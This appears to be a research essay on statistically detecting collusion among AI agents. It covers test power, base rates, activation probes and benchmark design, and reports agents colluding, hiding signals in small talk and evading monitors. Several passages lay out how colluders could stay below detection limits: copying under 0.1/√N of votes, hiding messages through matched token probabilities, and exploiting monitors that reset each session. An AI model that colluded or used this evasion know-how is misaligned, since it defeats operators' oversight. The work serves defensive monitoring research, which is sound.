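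The operator must also know the baseline precisely. If honest pairs agree 59% of the time but the operator assumes 58%, the test with 3,700 rounds will flag about 34% of honest pairs instead of 5%. An operator who has to estimate the baseline needs about 7,500 rounds from the suspected pair and another 7,500 from honest pairs. The library *evalci* (2026), written for comparing language models, does this kind of two-sample calculation. It can also simulate cases where shared difficulty links the two sets of results.

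Searching more pairs adds comparatively few rounds. Testing all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 agents takes only about 910 rounds when honest pairs agree half the time. However, both agents in a pair must take part in every round counted for that pair. If all 40 agents vote on every change, 540 changes are enough to test all 780 pairs. The operator needs 780 × 540, or about 421,000, changes if only two agents review each one.

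Other corrections can slightly reduce the number of rounds needed. Holm's procedure, which *evalci* includes, compares the smallest P value with 0.05/780, the next with 0.05/779, and so on until a P value exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never flags fewer pairs. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of flagged pairs that are innocent. If five colluders form ten pairs that each agree 60% of the time, it needs roughly 420 rounds instead of 540. If only one pair colludes, it saves almost no rounds.

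### Four times the data for half the correlation

The same arithmetic works for correlations. If two agents each approve half the time, the correlation between their votes is twice their agreement rate minus one, so 60% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.2.

When two agents act independently, the correlation measured over N rounds varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. A test therefore flags a pair whose measured correlation exceeds z/√N, where z depends on the false-alarm rate. If the true correlation ρ is exactly at that threshold, the measured value lands above it about half the time. At 50% power, then,

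smallest detectable ρ = z/√N, or N = (z/ρ)²

Halving the correlation quadruples the number of rounds. For 80% power, the operator adds 0.842 to z.

Xu and colleagues confirmed the rule in simulation. For a test of all 28 pairs among eight bidders, z should be 3.12. As the number of rounds, N, rose from 200 to 20,000, the smallest detectable correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.022, and its product with √N stayed between 3.10 and 3.12.

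Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.053 between copies of one model. A two-sided 5% test has a critical z of 1.96, so it needs (1.96/0.053)², or about 1,400 rounds, to detect this correlation in one pair half the time. Searching all 4,950 pairs among 100 agents raises the critical z to 4.415 and the requirement to about 6,900 rounds. For 80% power, one pair needs about 2,800 rounds and the full search about 9,800. Xu and colleagues' shortcut formula, √(2 ln(M²/α)/N) for M agents, is too cautious here, giving about 8,700 rounds for the full search at 50% power.

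All these figures assume that honest agents are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, the threshold eventually stops falling however much data the operator collects, as it did on Ethereum. Mutual information needs extra care because estimates from short logs are too high.

### Fewer observations than rows

A log with 150 rows rarely contains 150 independent observations. Suppose the 150 changes that A and B reviewed belong to 30 features, with five changes each. If A and B agree on one change to a feature, they will probably agree on the next, because the code and the arguments are similar. The formula for the equivalent number of independent agents also works for rows that come in groups:

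N / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

Here m is the number of rows in each group, and r is the correlation between rows in the same group. With m = 5 and r = 0.5, the 150 votes are equivalent to 50 independent votes. The operator would need 450 votes to get the power that the first calculation gave for 150.

The loss can be much greater. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each of its rules. A model's results on questions from the same rule had an average correlation of 0.896, so the benchmark was equivalent to about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

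Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that grouping several questions under each passage tripled the standard error on a reading test, making it about as precise as a test with a ninth as many independent questions.

Episodes that share an agent's memory form another kind of group. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that check each other's work under a rule they cannot satisfy. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept the work anyway. Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history, then resumed it under different conditions. Wiping both agents' memory ended the collusion in every history, so the later episodes depended on the earlier ones.

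Telling GPT-6-Luna pairs that rewards had stopped lowered their collusion from 83% of episodes to 56%. If the roughly 130 episodes were independent, the P value would be about 0.001, but they came from only 15 histories. Collusion fell in eight of them, and Cahyono's test, which counted each history once, gave a P value of 0.11. Part of the difference between the two P values arises because Cahyono's test ignores the size of each change, but treating the episodes as independent greatly overstates the evidence.

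Having the same model rate a transcript again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, going from ten ratings to 20 raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123. An operator who has a language model read each transcript ten times should therefore not treat the results as ten independent verdicts.

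Adding agents does not necessarily add observations either. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same correction to teams, because agents that talk to each other tend to conform. The shared errors described earlier are also hard to adjust for. Kohli gave nine models 1,000 items, and all nine got the same 51 wrong. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty for people. The average correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explained only a small part of it. An operator who adjusts for human ratings of difficulty could still flag many honest agents.

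Behavior that drifts over time can cause false alarms. Suppose two honest sellers set prices independently, but each seller's price has a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous price. Over a limited period, the two prices will often drift together or apart by chance. For measuring the correlation between them, 1,000 rounds provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. A test designed to flag 5% of honest pairs would flag about 53% if it assumed the rounds were independent.

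Shuffling does not solve the problem if it breaks up the groups. Murtuza shuffled agents' names across individual wiki edits, even though each edit appeared in more than eight pairs on average. As future work, he suggests shuffling names across the whole table of relations between agents, which would preserve more of its structure. In A and B's case, the operator could keep all the changes to one feature together when shuffling, or shift one agent's entire sequence of votes in time.

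### Looking more than once

An operator who monitors agents continuously will want to check the results before all 150 rounds are in. Each check is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. If the operator applies a two-sided 5% test at equally spaced points as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 8% with two checks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with 20. If the operator keeps checking indefinitely, the test will eventually flag every honest pair.

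One solution is to set the threshold to limit false alarms over the whole period instead of at each check. Mohsin and Rahman did this for an alarm that could go off in any of a discussion's four rounds. They chose the threshold so that only 1% of honest discussions would set it off. In testing, 0.8% of honest discussions did, and the alarm caught 93% of attempts at collusion before the discussion ended.

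Another solution is to keep a running score that stays valid at every check. The score starts at 1, and the test multiplies it by 1.2 whenever A and B agree and by 0.8 whenever they disagree. Each multiplier is the probability of that result if the pair agrees 60% of the time, divided by its probability if the pair agrees 50% of the time (0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5). The test flags the pair if the score ever reaches 20.

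For an honest pair that agrees half the time, the score's expected value never changes, because the average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1. The chance that such a score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, so the operator can check after every vote and keep the false-alarm rate at 5% or below. For a pair that agrees 60% of the time, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.020 per vote. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, so the test takes about 150 votes on average. Some colluding pairs will take much longer, but the test will eventually flag them all if they keep colluding.

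### A ceiling on every test

So far, each calculation has assumed a particular test. A cleverer one might use more of the log, but there is a limit to what any test can achieve. It depends on the divergence ε between honest and colluding records:

ε = Σ P(record if honest) · ln [ P(record if honest) / P(record if colluding) ]

The sum covers every possible record, and the result is in nats. It is zero if collusion leaves the probability of every record unchanged.

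Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies a classical bound to AI agents:

power ≤ α + √(ε/2)

Any test flags some set of possible records. Its power can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between honest and colluding records, because that distance is the largest possible difference between a set's probability under collusion and its probability under honest behavior. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(ε/2).

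Suppose colluders agree 55% of the time and honest pairs agree 50% of the time. The divergence ε for one vote is about 0.005 nats, so √(ε/2) is 0.05. A test of a single vote with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has at most 10% power.

When rounds are independent, the probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities for each round. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the divergences for each round add up. The table applies this to the same colluders, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

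| Independent votes | Total divergence (nats) | Ceiling on power | Power of counting agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 55% | 26% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 76% | 41% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 100% | 64% |

The last two columns differ because the bound is loose, not because a better test exists. If each agent approves half the time and the rounds are independent, counting agreements is already the most powerful test for this pattern. The bound can show that a log is too short, but not that it is long enough.

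Divergence does not add up across agents in the same way. In Xu and colleagues' bidding scheme, the colluders' joint record has a nonzero divergence even though each colluder's own record has a divergence of zero.

A monitor that sees only part of the log has a lower ceiling on its power. If it sees a random quarter of the messages and each message adds separately to the divergence, the divergence falls to a quarter and the ceiling's margin above α halves. In the 100-vote example, the ceiling would drop from 55% to 30%. The loss is smaller if messages repeat the same clue, because one copy is then nearly as informative as all of them.

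Ghanem points out that agents can exploit monitors that start afresh in each session. In a session of 20 votes, the colluders in the table produce a divergence of only 0.1 nats, which keeps the power of any single-session test below 28%. Ghanem suggests linking sessions by agent and using tests that accumulate evidence across sessions, like the running score above. Linking 20 sessions would give the monitor 400 votes. The paper has no measured results yet, because the numbers in its results tables are placeholders for planned experiments.

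### How much colluders can hide

The ceiling also implies that colluders could stay hidden as the log grows by colluding less often. Suppose B secretly copies A's vote in a share s of rounds and votes independently in the rest. The correlation between their votes is then s, and the divergence per round is about s²/2. Any test's power stays within five percentage points of its false-alarm rate if the total divergence over N rounds, about N · s²/2, is at most 0.005 nats. B can stay under that limit by keeping s below about 0.1/√N.

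| Votes in the log | Largest safe share of copied votes | Copied votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

At a fixed risk of detection, the number of votes that colluding agents can copy grows with the square root of the log's length. This is the square-root law from steganography. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives a simple version, in which a cover four times as large can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk. The law doesn't give the actual number of bits, because the constant depends on the cover and the method.

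*Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) traces the law to the mathematics of hypothesis testing. In a text of n symbols, a sender can safely alter about √n. Those changes can carry on the order of √n · log n bits, because their positions also carry information.

Under this law, a monitor that keeps collecting episodes will eventually catch colluders who use a fixed share of their votes or messages. To stay hidden, colluders must reduce that share as the number of episodes grows. But 100 copied votes in a million could still do serious damage if each one approves a security flaw.

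The law also holds only if the sender cannot imitate the cover perfectly. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking it "with a pinch of salt", because in some models the hidden message can grow in proportion to the cover. Much of the disagreement is about which models are realistic. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* studies the extreme case, where hidden messages leave the statistics of the text unchanged. The divergence is then zero, so no test can have power above α.

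Covers also differ in quality. According to *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023), a uniform image hides a message much less securely than a richly textured one, so the law cannot be used unchanged. By analogy, a free-form code review has more room for hidden messages than a form with three checkboxes.

Language models may come unusually close to the perfect case, in which the divergence between honest and collusive messages is zero. A model generates text by sampling from probabilities, and an agent with access to those probabilities could choose words that carry a hidden message while still matching the probabilities exactly. That zero would apply only to the messages. The divergence for messages and actions together can be larger and is never smaller, which is a reason to test both.

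### When almost nobody colludes

With 20 rigged auctions in 1,000, a fairly accurate classifier raised more false flags than real ones, and the share of false flags is much higher when collusion is rarer. Suppose 100 of a million episodes are collusive, a base rate of 0.01%. A test with 50% power and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 50 of them, but it also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 episodes. Only 50 of the 10,049 alarms are real, or about one in 200. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack cost roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, the operator would spend about $60,000 on reading for each real case.

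Perfect power would improve this only to one in 101. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more, but it also reduces power. The next table assumes that each episode has 150 independent votes, that honest pairs agree half the time, and that colluding pairs agree 60% of the time.

| False-alarm rate | Power | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
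| 5% | 79% | 79 | 49,995 | 1 in 630 |
| 1% | 55% | 55 | 9,999 | 1 in 180 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 26 | 1,000 | 1 in 40 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 10 | 100 | 1 in 11 |

If 1% of episodes were collusive, about one in three alarms from a test with 50% power and a 1% false-alarm rate would be real. Operators rarely know the base rate of collusion, and it can change suddenly when agents discover a new way to communicate.

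A second test on the flagged episodes can help. If it also has 50% power and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first test's, it leaves 25 real cases and 100 false alarms, so one in five of the remaining episodes is real. It removes fewer false alarms if it tends to make the same errors as the first test. For example, if honest agents agreed because the changes were easy, a second test based on agreement would probably flag them again. Replaying a decision with a reworded message would be a better follow-up.

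The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than an alarm. With 50% power and a 1% false-alarm rate, an alarm multiplies the odds of collusion by 50, while no alarm only cuts them roughly in half. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar point about attempts to provoke harmful behavior. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the attack also works on 85% of safe models, one failed attack divides those odds by only 1.5.

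Suppose colluding pairs of agents approve 60% of planted flaws and honest pairs approve 20%. If the outcomes are independent, each flaw a pair rejects halves the odds that the pair is colluding, and each flaw it approves triples them.

### Setting a threshold of one in a thousand

An operator who sets the threshold from honest episodes, as in outlier analysis, needs at least 999 of them for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Mohsin and Rahman used a standard version of this method, conformal calibration, which sorts the scores of m honest episodes from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, where α is the false-alarm rate. With 999 episodes and a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest score.

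This keeps the false-alarm rate at 0.1% on average over many possible sets of 999 episodes, but for any one set there is a 37% chance that the true rate is above 0.1% and a 14% chance that it is above 0.2%. To be 95% confident that a fixed threshold has a rate below 0.1%, the operator needs 2,995 honest episodes with no false alarms. For a rate below 1%, the operator needs 299, the same number Kaur gives for ruling out harmful behavior that occurs in 1% of trials.

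Estimating the false-alarm rate accurately takes more episodes. Mohsin and Rahman had 1,900 honest committee episodes, so a rate of 1% meant 19 false alarms. They added another 1,994 to study a rate of 0.1%, which still meant only four false alarms. Their strongest probe caught 86% of attempts at the 1% setting and 70% at the 0.1% setting. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth of its value, an operator needs roughly 100 false alarms, which takes about 100,000 honest episodes.

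These numbers again refer to independent episodes. The 1,900 committee episodes came from 50 scenarios, or 38 per scenario. If false alarms within a scenario had a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,900 episodes would be equivalent to about 400 independent ones.

Changing the task raised the false alarm rates of Mohsin and Rahman's thresholds, just as rewording the prompts had. A probe moved from the committee task to code review still ranked episodes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994. But the threshold that had flagged 1% of honest committees flagged 2.5% of honest review boards. When a probe moved from code review to the committee task, the rate rose to 4%. At a 4% false alarm rate, a test with 50% power and the same 100 colluding episodes in a million would have one real alarm in 800, instead of one in 200. Mohsin and Rahman recommend resetting the threshold on honest episodes of the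 new task, which requires no examples of collusion.

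## Whether results on staged collusion hold for real collusion

A detector's power depends on how colluders behave, and most measurements of power come from staged collusion. Researchers tell some agents to collude, tell the others nothing, and check how well the detector separates the two groups.

Suppose a researcher gives A and B a private note asking them to push weak changes through without anyone noticing. Unlike ordinary reviewers, A and B have read the note, decided to follow it, and acted on that decision. If every agent that gets a note follows it, these three differences always occur together, and a detector that responds to any one of them can get a perfect score. A high score then shows only that the detector responds to at least one of them. The detector might miss A and B if they began colluding without a note, because the difference it responds to might be absent.

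The note often also determines how the agents collude. Denamganaï told sellers to signal with the first letter of each message, so the experiment measured power against that kind of code. Staging affects the false-alarm rate less, because that rate depends only on honest agents.

### Agents that refuse

Mohsin and Rahman designed their benchmark to separate the instruction from the decision. In the committee task, three to eight copies of the model Qwen3-14B discuss a case for four rounds, then vote. The evidence supports one option, and the colluders want the other. The benchmark also includes agents that resemble colluders.

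| What the selected agents receive | Episodes | All of them vote for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to collude | 1,000 | 41% |
| The same instruction, plus a note that they have decided to refuse | 300 | 4% |
| An honest reason to coordinate in private | 600 | 2% |
| A preference for the target, which they may state openly | 150 | 1% |
| Instruction to deceive the committee alone | 300 | 43% |
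| Nothing, but the chair tells everyone that costs favor the target | 150 | – |

These total 2,500 committee episodes. Mohsin and Rahman also ran 700 ordinary committees and 1,100 episodes in which the selected agents could choose whether to take part. The code-review task adds 1,476 episodes, 504 of them attempts at collusion.

An early version of the benchmark lacked most of the look-alikes. A classifier reached an AUROC of 1.00 on that version, but it also flagged every "colluder" that had no partner.

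### Reading the answer off the votes

Mohsin and Rahman count an attempt as successful if every colluder votes for the target. Any detector with access to the votes can therefore find successful collusion without measuring coordination. They tested a rule that flags a committee if anybody votes for the target. It had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Two language models that read the discussion also did much worse before the vote, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.97 after it.

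The rule works because honest committees rarely choose the target. Honest code-review boards approve some flawed changes, so the same rule caught only 15% of attempts there at a 1% false-alarm rate. It would be useless for A and B, whose borderline changes honest reviewers approve half the time.

A test that compares A's and B's votes over many changes can still use the votes as evidence, but it cannot prevent the first bad merges. Researchers would also overstate its power if they tried it only on successful collusion, which in the committee task would leave out the 588 of 1,000 attempts that failed.

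### What a transcript can show

Mohsin and Rahman's classifier based on public positions caught only 5% of committee attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. It caught none of the 57% of attempts in which no colluder argued publicly for the target before the vote. To determine these positions, a language model labeled each message as supporting one option, the other or neither. Its labels matched the majority view of three people on 97% of a sample of 60 messages.

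Going by the published figures, about 14% of silent attempts succeeded, compared with about 78% of attempts in which a colluder spoke up for the target. A monitor that reads only transcripts therefore has more evidence of the attempts that do the most harm, although an operator would also want to know about agents that tried and failed.

Mohsin and Rahman treat the 5% as an upper limit for monitors that read text. In their own results, however, a language model that read the whole conversation caught 25% of attempts and a simple classifier based on word counts caught 20%, so the wording evidently contains information beyond the positions.

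Some of that information may come from the instruction to collude rather than from collusion. A classifier given only message length, speaking position, message count and committee size separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC was only 0.54, close to chance, when it had to separate colluders from agents that had received the instruction and refused. A transcript monitor can therefore score well in a staged test without detecting any coordination.

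The 5% detection rate is also for a single discussion. Suppose an operator runs the same agents through 81 committees and investigates them if the alarm goes off at least three times. If the committees are independent, an alarm that catches 5% of attempts and flags 1% of honest discussions would catch 78% of groups that collude every time, while flagging just under 5% of honest groups. Weak evidence in each transcript can therefore be enough to detect collusion if the same agents keep colluding and the operator can link their episodes.

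Agents' actions can reveal collusion that is hard to detect in their messages. NARCBench, a benchmark that Rose and colleagues released in April 2026, includes a blackjack task in which one player tracks the cards and hides the count in small talk. The partner bets more when the count is favorable. A Qwen model that read the conversation flagged only one of 20 colluding games. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 20, but it also flagged all 20 honest games. It distinguished colluding from honest games perfectly only after seeing examples of this kind of signaling.

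The bets were more reliable evidence of the scheme. The partner's bets had an average correlation of 0.42 with the count, while everyone else's averaged about zero. In a game of eight hands, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. The partner's correlation did so in ten of the 20 colluding games, so a test on bets alone would have caught about half of them. However, the analyst would have to know to compare bets with the count, and an honest player who counted cards without a partner would look the same.

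### Near-perfect scores from activations

Other detectors use data from inside the model. As an agent reads and writes, each layer of its network represents the text so far as thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers build an activation probe by recording these numbers for colluders and honest agents, then fitting a weighted sum that separates the two groups. Colluders can keep their plan out of the transcript, but it may still affect their activations. Everything else in an agent's context also affects them, including its private instructions.

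Probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 on NARCBench's main task, a four-agent committee with two colluders, for all four models that Rose and colleagues tested. The best way of combining the agents' scores reached 0.99 to 1.00 on blackjack. On six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review or slanting a news story, the best method for each model averaged between 0.72 and 0.93. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best method on Llama 3.1 70B detected only 38% of collusion on these tasks.

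The main task's colluding examples were also unusually clear. Rose and colleagues generated 50 attempts but kept only the 36 in which both colluders voted for the target and showed some sign of coordinating.

The researchers knew that a probe might respond to the prompt, so they varied the prompt's wording and tried to train a second probe to distinguish between two random halves of the honest agents. The second probe could not do so, which suggests that their procedure does not find differences where none exist. But no agent in either half was told to collude, so this check cannot show whether the main probe was responding to that instruction.

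### Instruction or decision

Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on their own data using the NARCBench recipe. The probe could not distinguish agents that had refused to collude from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary agents.

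If 1,000 agents were told to collude and 900 refused, a detector with AcMAS's rates would flag 88 colluders and 765 refusers, so only about one in ten flagged agents would be colluding.

A probe trained on data that included refusers and the other look-alikes separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00, but the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence saying that they had declined. When the researchers deleted the instruction, the private messages and that sentence, then ran the same public messages through the model again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less in three further tests, to 0.75 on code review and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two larger models. Deleting text also gives the probe unfamiliar inputs, which may account for part of each fall.

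Another comparison avoids that complication. The probe flagged 90% of episodes in which the colluders acted on their instruction. It still flagged 59% of those in which they received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target.

Such a probe can still be useful. If an attacker slips an instruction into a web page that an agent reads, the operator would want an alarm whether or not the agent obeyed, because the operator may never see the instruction. But the alarm would be poor evidence that the agent had colluded.

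To isolate the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman used the episodes in which agents with the same prompt chose for themselves whether to join. By their broader definition of joining, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on the clearest cases had an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. It still scored 0.73 on the original colluders and refusers after the instruction was gone, so activations carry some information about the decision. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, even the best version caught only 45% of attempts. More examples did not help, and the probe's worst false alarms were on honest agents that had agreed on something in private.

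### A goal trained into the weights

Real collusion might come from training, with no instruction to collude in any prompt. Mohsin and Rahman imitated this by fine-tuning two copies of the model. They trained one on the replies of agents that had followed an instruction to collude, with that instruction deleted, and the other on the replies of honest coordinators. Both copies then took part in ten new scenarios with the same honest prompt. In a pilot, the first copy voted for the target 96% of the time and the second never did.

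Probes trained only on instructed agents separated the two copies with an AUROC of up to 0.995. This is the best evidence that a probe can respond to something other than an instruction. The AUROC stayed at 0.99 on public messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the target.

The alarm worked less well. At the threshold meant to flag 1% of honest episodes, the strongest probe flagged every episode with the collusive copy, but also 21% of those with the honest copy and 28% of those with the original model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms, but caught only 14% of the episodes with the collusive copy. The test also covers only one pair of fine-tuned copies. The collusive copy may have learned the colluders' style of writing along with their goal, and a probe could respond to either.

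### Collusion that nobody asked for

The most direct test uses agents that collude without being prompted to. Shi and colleagues built an environment in which two agents judge each other's work over ten rounds, but a limit on message length keeps each from sending enough for the other to check it properly. Some agents approve the work anyway. Rose and colleagues ran 480 rounds in this environment and counted 229 as collusive. Of their five ways of combining probe scores, three did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73.

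Even that figure is hard to interpret. The 480 rounds came from only 48 runs, so they were not independent, and reporting the best of five methods tends to overstate how well it performs. Rose and colleagues also could not tell whether the agents had colluded deliberately or just shown poor judgment.

Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to episodes that Shi and colleagues had released, and its AUROC was 0.50. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.89, because those agents discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues studied different episodes and found that colluding agents almost never mentioned their coordination, though they checked only the agents' explanations of their verdicts and their later reflections. Unprompted collusion may therefore be easy or hard to find in text, depending on the model and on which text the monitor reads.

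Unprompted cases also take many runs to produce. Rose and colleagues tried to recreate the message-board behavior from the Hugging Face incident with an open model. In 1,152 runs of four agents each, only four agents posted a solution for others to use. In *Colosseum*, adding a private channel without prompting the agents to collude had no detectable average effect on their actions.

### Detectors that need no examples

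Some methods, such as J-PACT (Molinari and Bettineschi, November 2026), avoid training on staged collusion. J-PACT searches for concepts that two agents share more with each other than with their teammates. It translates each agent's activations into a weighted list of words the model is disposed to say, then compares the lists.

For example, suppose "conceal" makes up 16% of A's list and 9% of B's. J-PACT takes the geometric mean, √(0.16 × 0.09), or 12%. If the average for pairs of A or B with an outsider is 2%, "conceal" adds 10 percentage points to the evidence against A and B.

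Without any labels, J-PACT nearly matched the trained probes on blackjack, with an average AUROC of 0.99. On NARCBench's committees, its average AUROC rose from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three. J-PACT fails when agents have different roles. It also cannot tell the colluding pair from the other two agents in a group of four, because each pair is the other's comparison group.

J-PACT needs no staged examples for training, but its scores still come from staged collusion. NARCBench's two colluders share a private instruction and conversation, so they would probably share concepts even if they both refused to collude. Molinari and Bettineschi did not test agents that refused.

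They also report that 86 of 100 colluders had concepts such as deception, concealment or remorse in their activations before replying, compared with 33 when the same agents were given honest instructions. The true gap is probably smaller, since they chose the word lists from words that were common in colluders' activations.

*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) proposes another method that doesn't use labels. It measures the mutual information between the internal states of each pair of agents, then splits the agents into two groups with as little mutual information between the groups as possible.

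In the main control, 12 small networks each learned separately to imitate one of three fixed rules. Networks with the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time without any contact. Two standard methods that grouped the networks by behavior found three coalitions, which would be false alarms. The method based on internal states found none.

This seems to answer the objection that honest copies look like colluders, but the result depended on giving each network different random inputs during the test. When Berg and colleagues gave the networks the same inputs, the false coalitions appeared in the internal states too. An operator could not give A and B different random inputs during their actual reviews, because both have to read the same code.

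The successful detections have a related weakness. In that experiment, members of a group received the same target as part of their input. Once trained, each network's internal state depended only on its own input, so the method detected shared input rather than communication. The tests on a language model tracked four names in a prompt rather than four interacting agents. Berg and colleagues recommend the method for screening, not as a collusion detector by itself.

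### Who can read activations

All these methods need access to the agents' internal states. A company that runs open models has this access, and so does a developer monitoring its own models. Rose and colleagues write that outside evaluators also routinely get it before a model's release. But an auditor who has only logs or API access lacks it. The volunteers who investigated the German wiki had only its public record.

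An auditor could sometimes recreate the activations by running a log through an open model. That requires each agent's full context, including any private instruction, and an auditor who has the instruction can read it directly, so this would help mainly if the goal of colluding came from training. J-PACT also needs all the agents to be copies of one model, which rules out teams that combine several developers' models.

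### What a fair test needs

Mohsin and Rahman turned their findings into a checklist for collusion monitors. For a detector that uses only transcripts and actions, the most important checks are these:

- Score before the outcome, and count every attempt. If the detector uses votes from earlier episodes, honest agents must sometimes choose the colluders' option for good reasons. Otherwise a single vote gives the answer away.
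- Include refusers and honest coordinators among the negatives. Refusers show whether the instruction alone changes how agents write. Honest coordinators matter even more for tests on actions, because they also talk in private and may act together.
- Test on collusion that nobody prompted, and report it separately. The number of cases limits what the result can show. A detector that caught four out of four could still have a true power of only 40%.
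- Report the share of attempts caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, with enough honest episodes to measure that rate. Mohsin and Rahman found that no part of NARCBench's set of varied tasks had more than 36 honest runs. One false alarm in 36 is already 2.8%, so those runs cannot establish a 1% rate.

The test should also include agents that know about the monitor, since real colluders may try to evade it. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal states, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. However, these agents were only following a prompt, and agents trained against the monitor might evade it more successfully.
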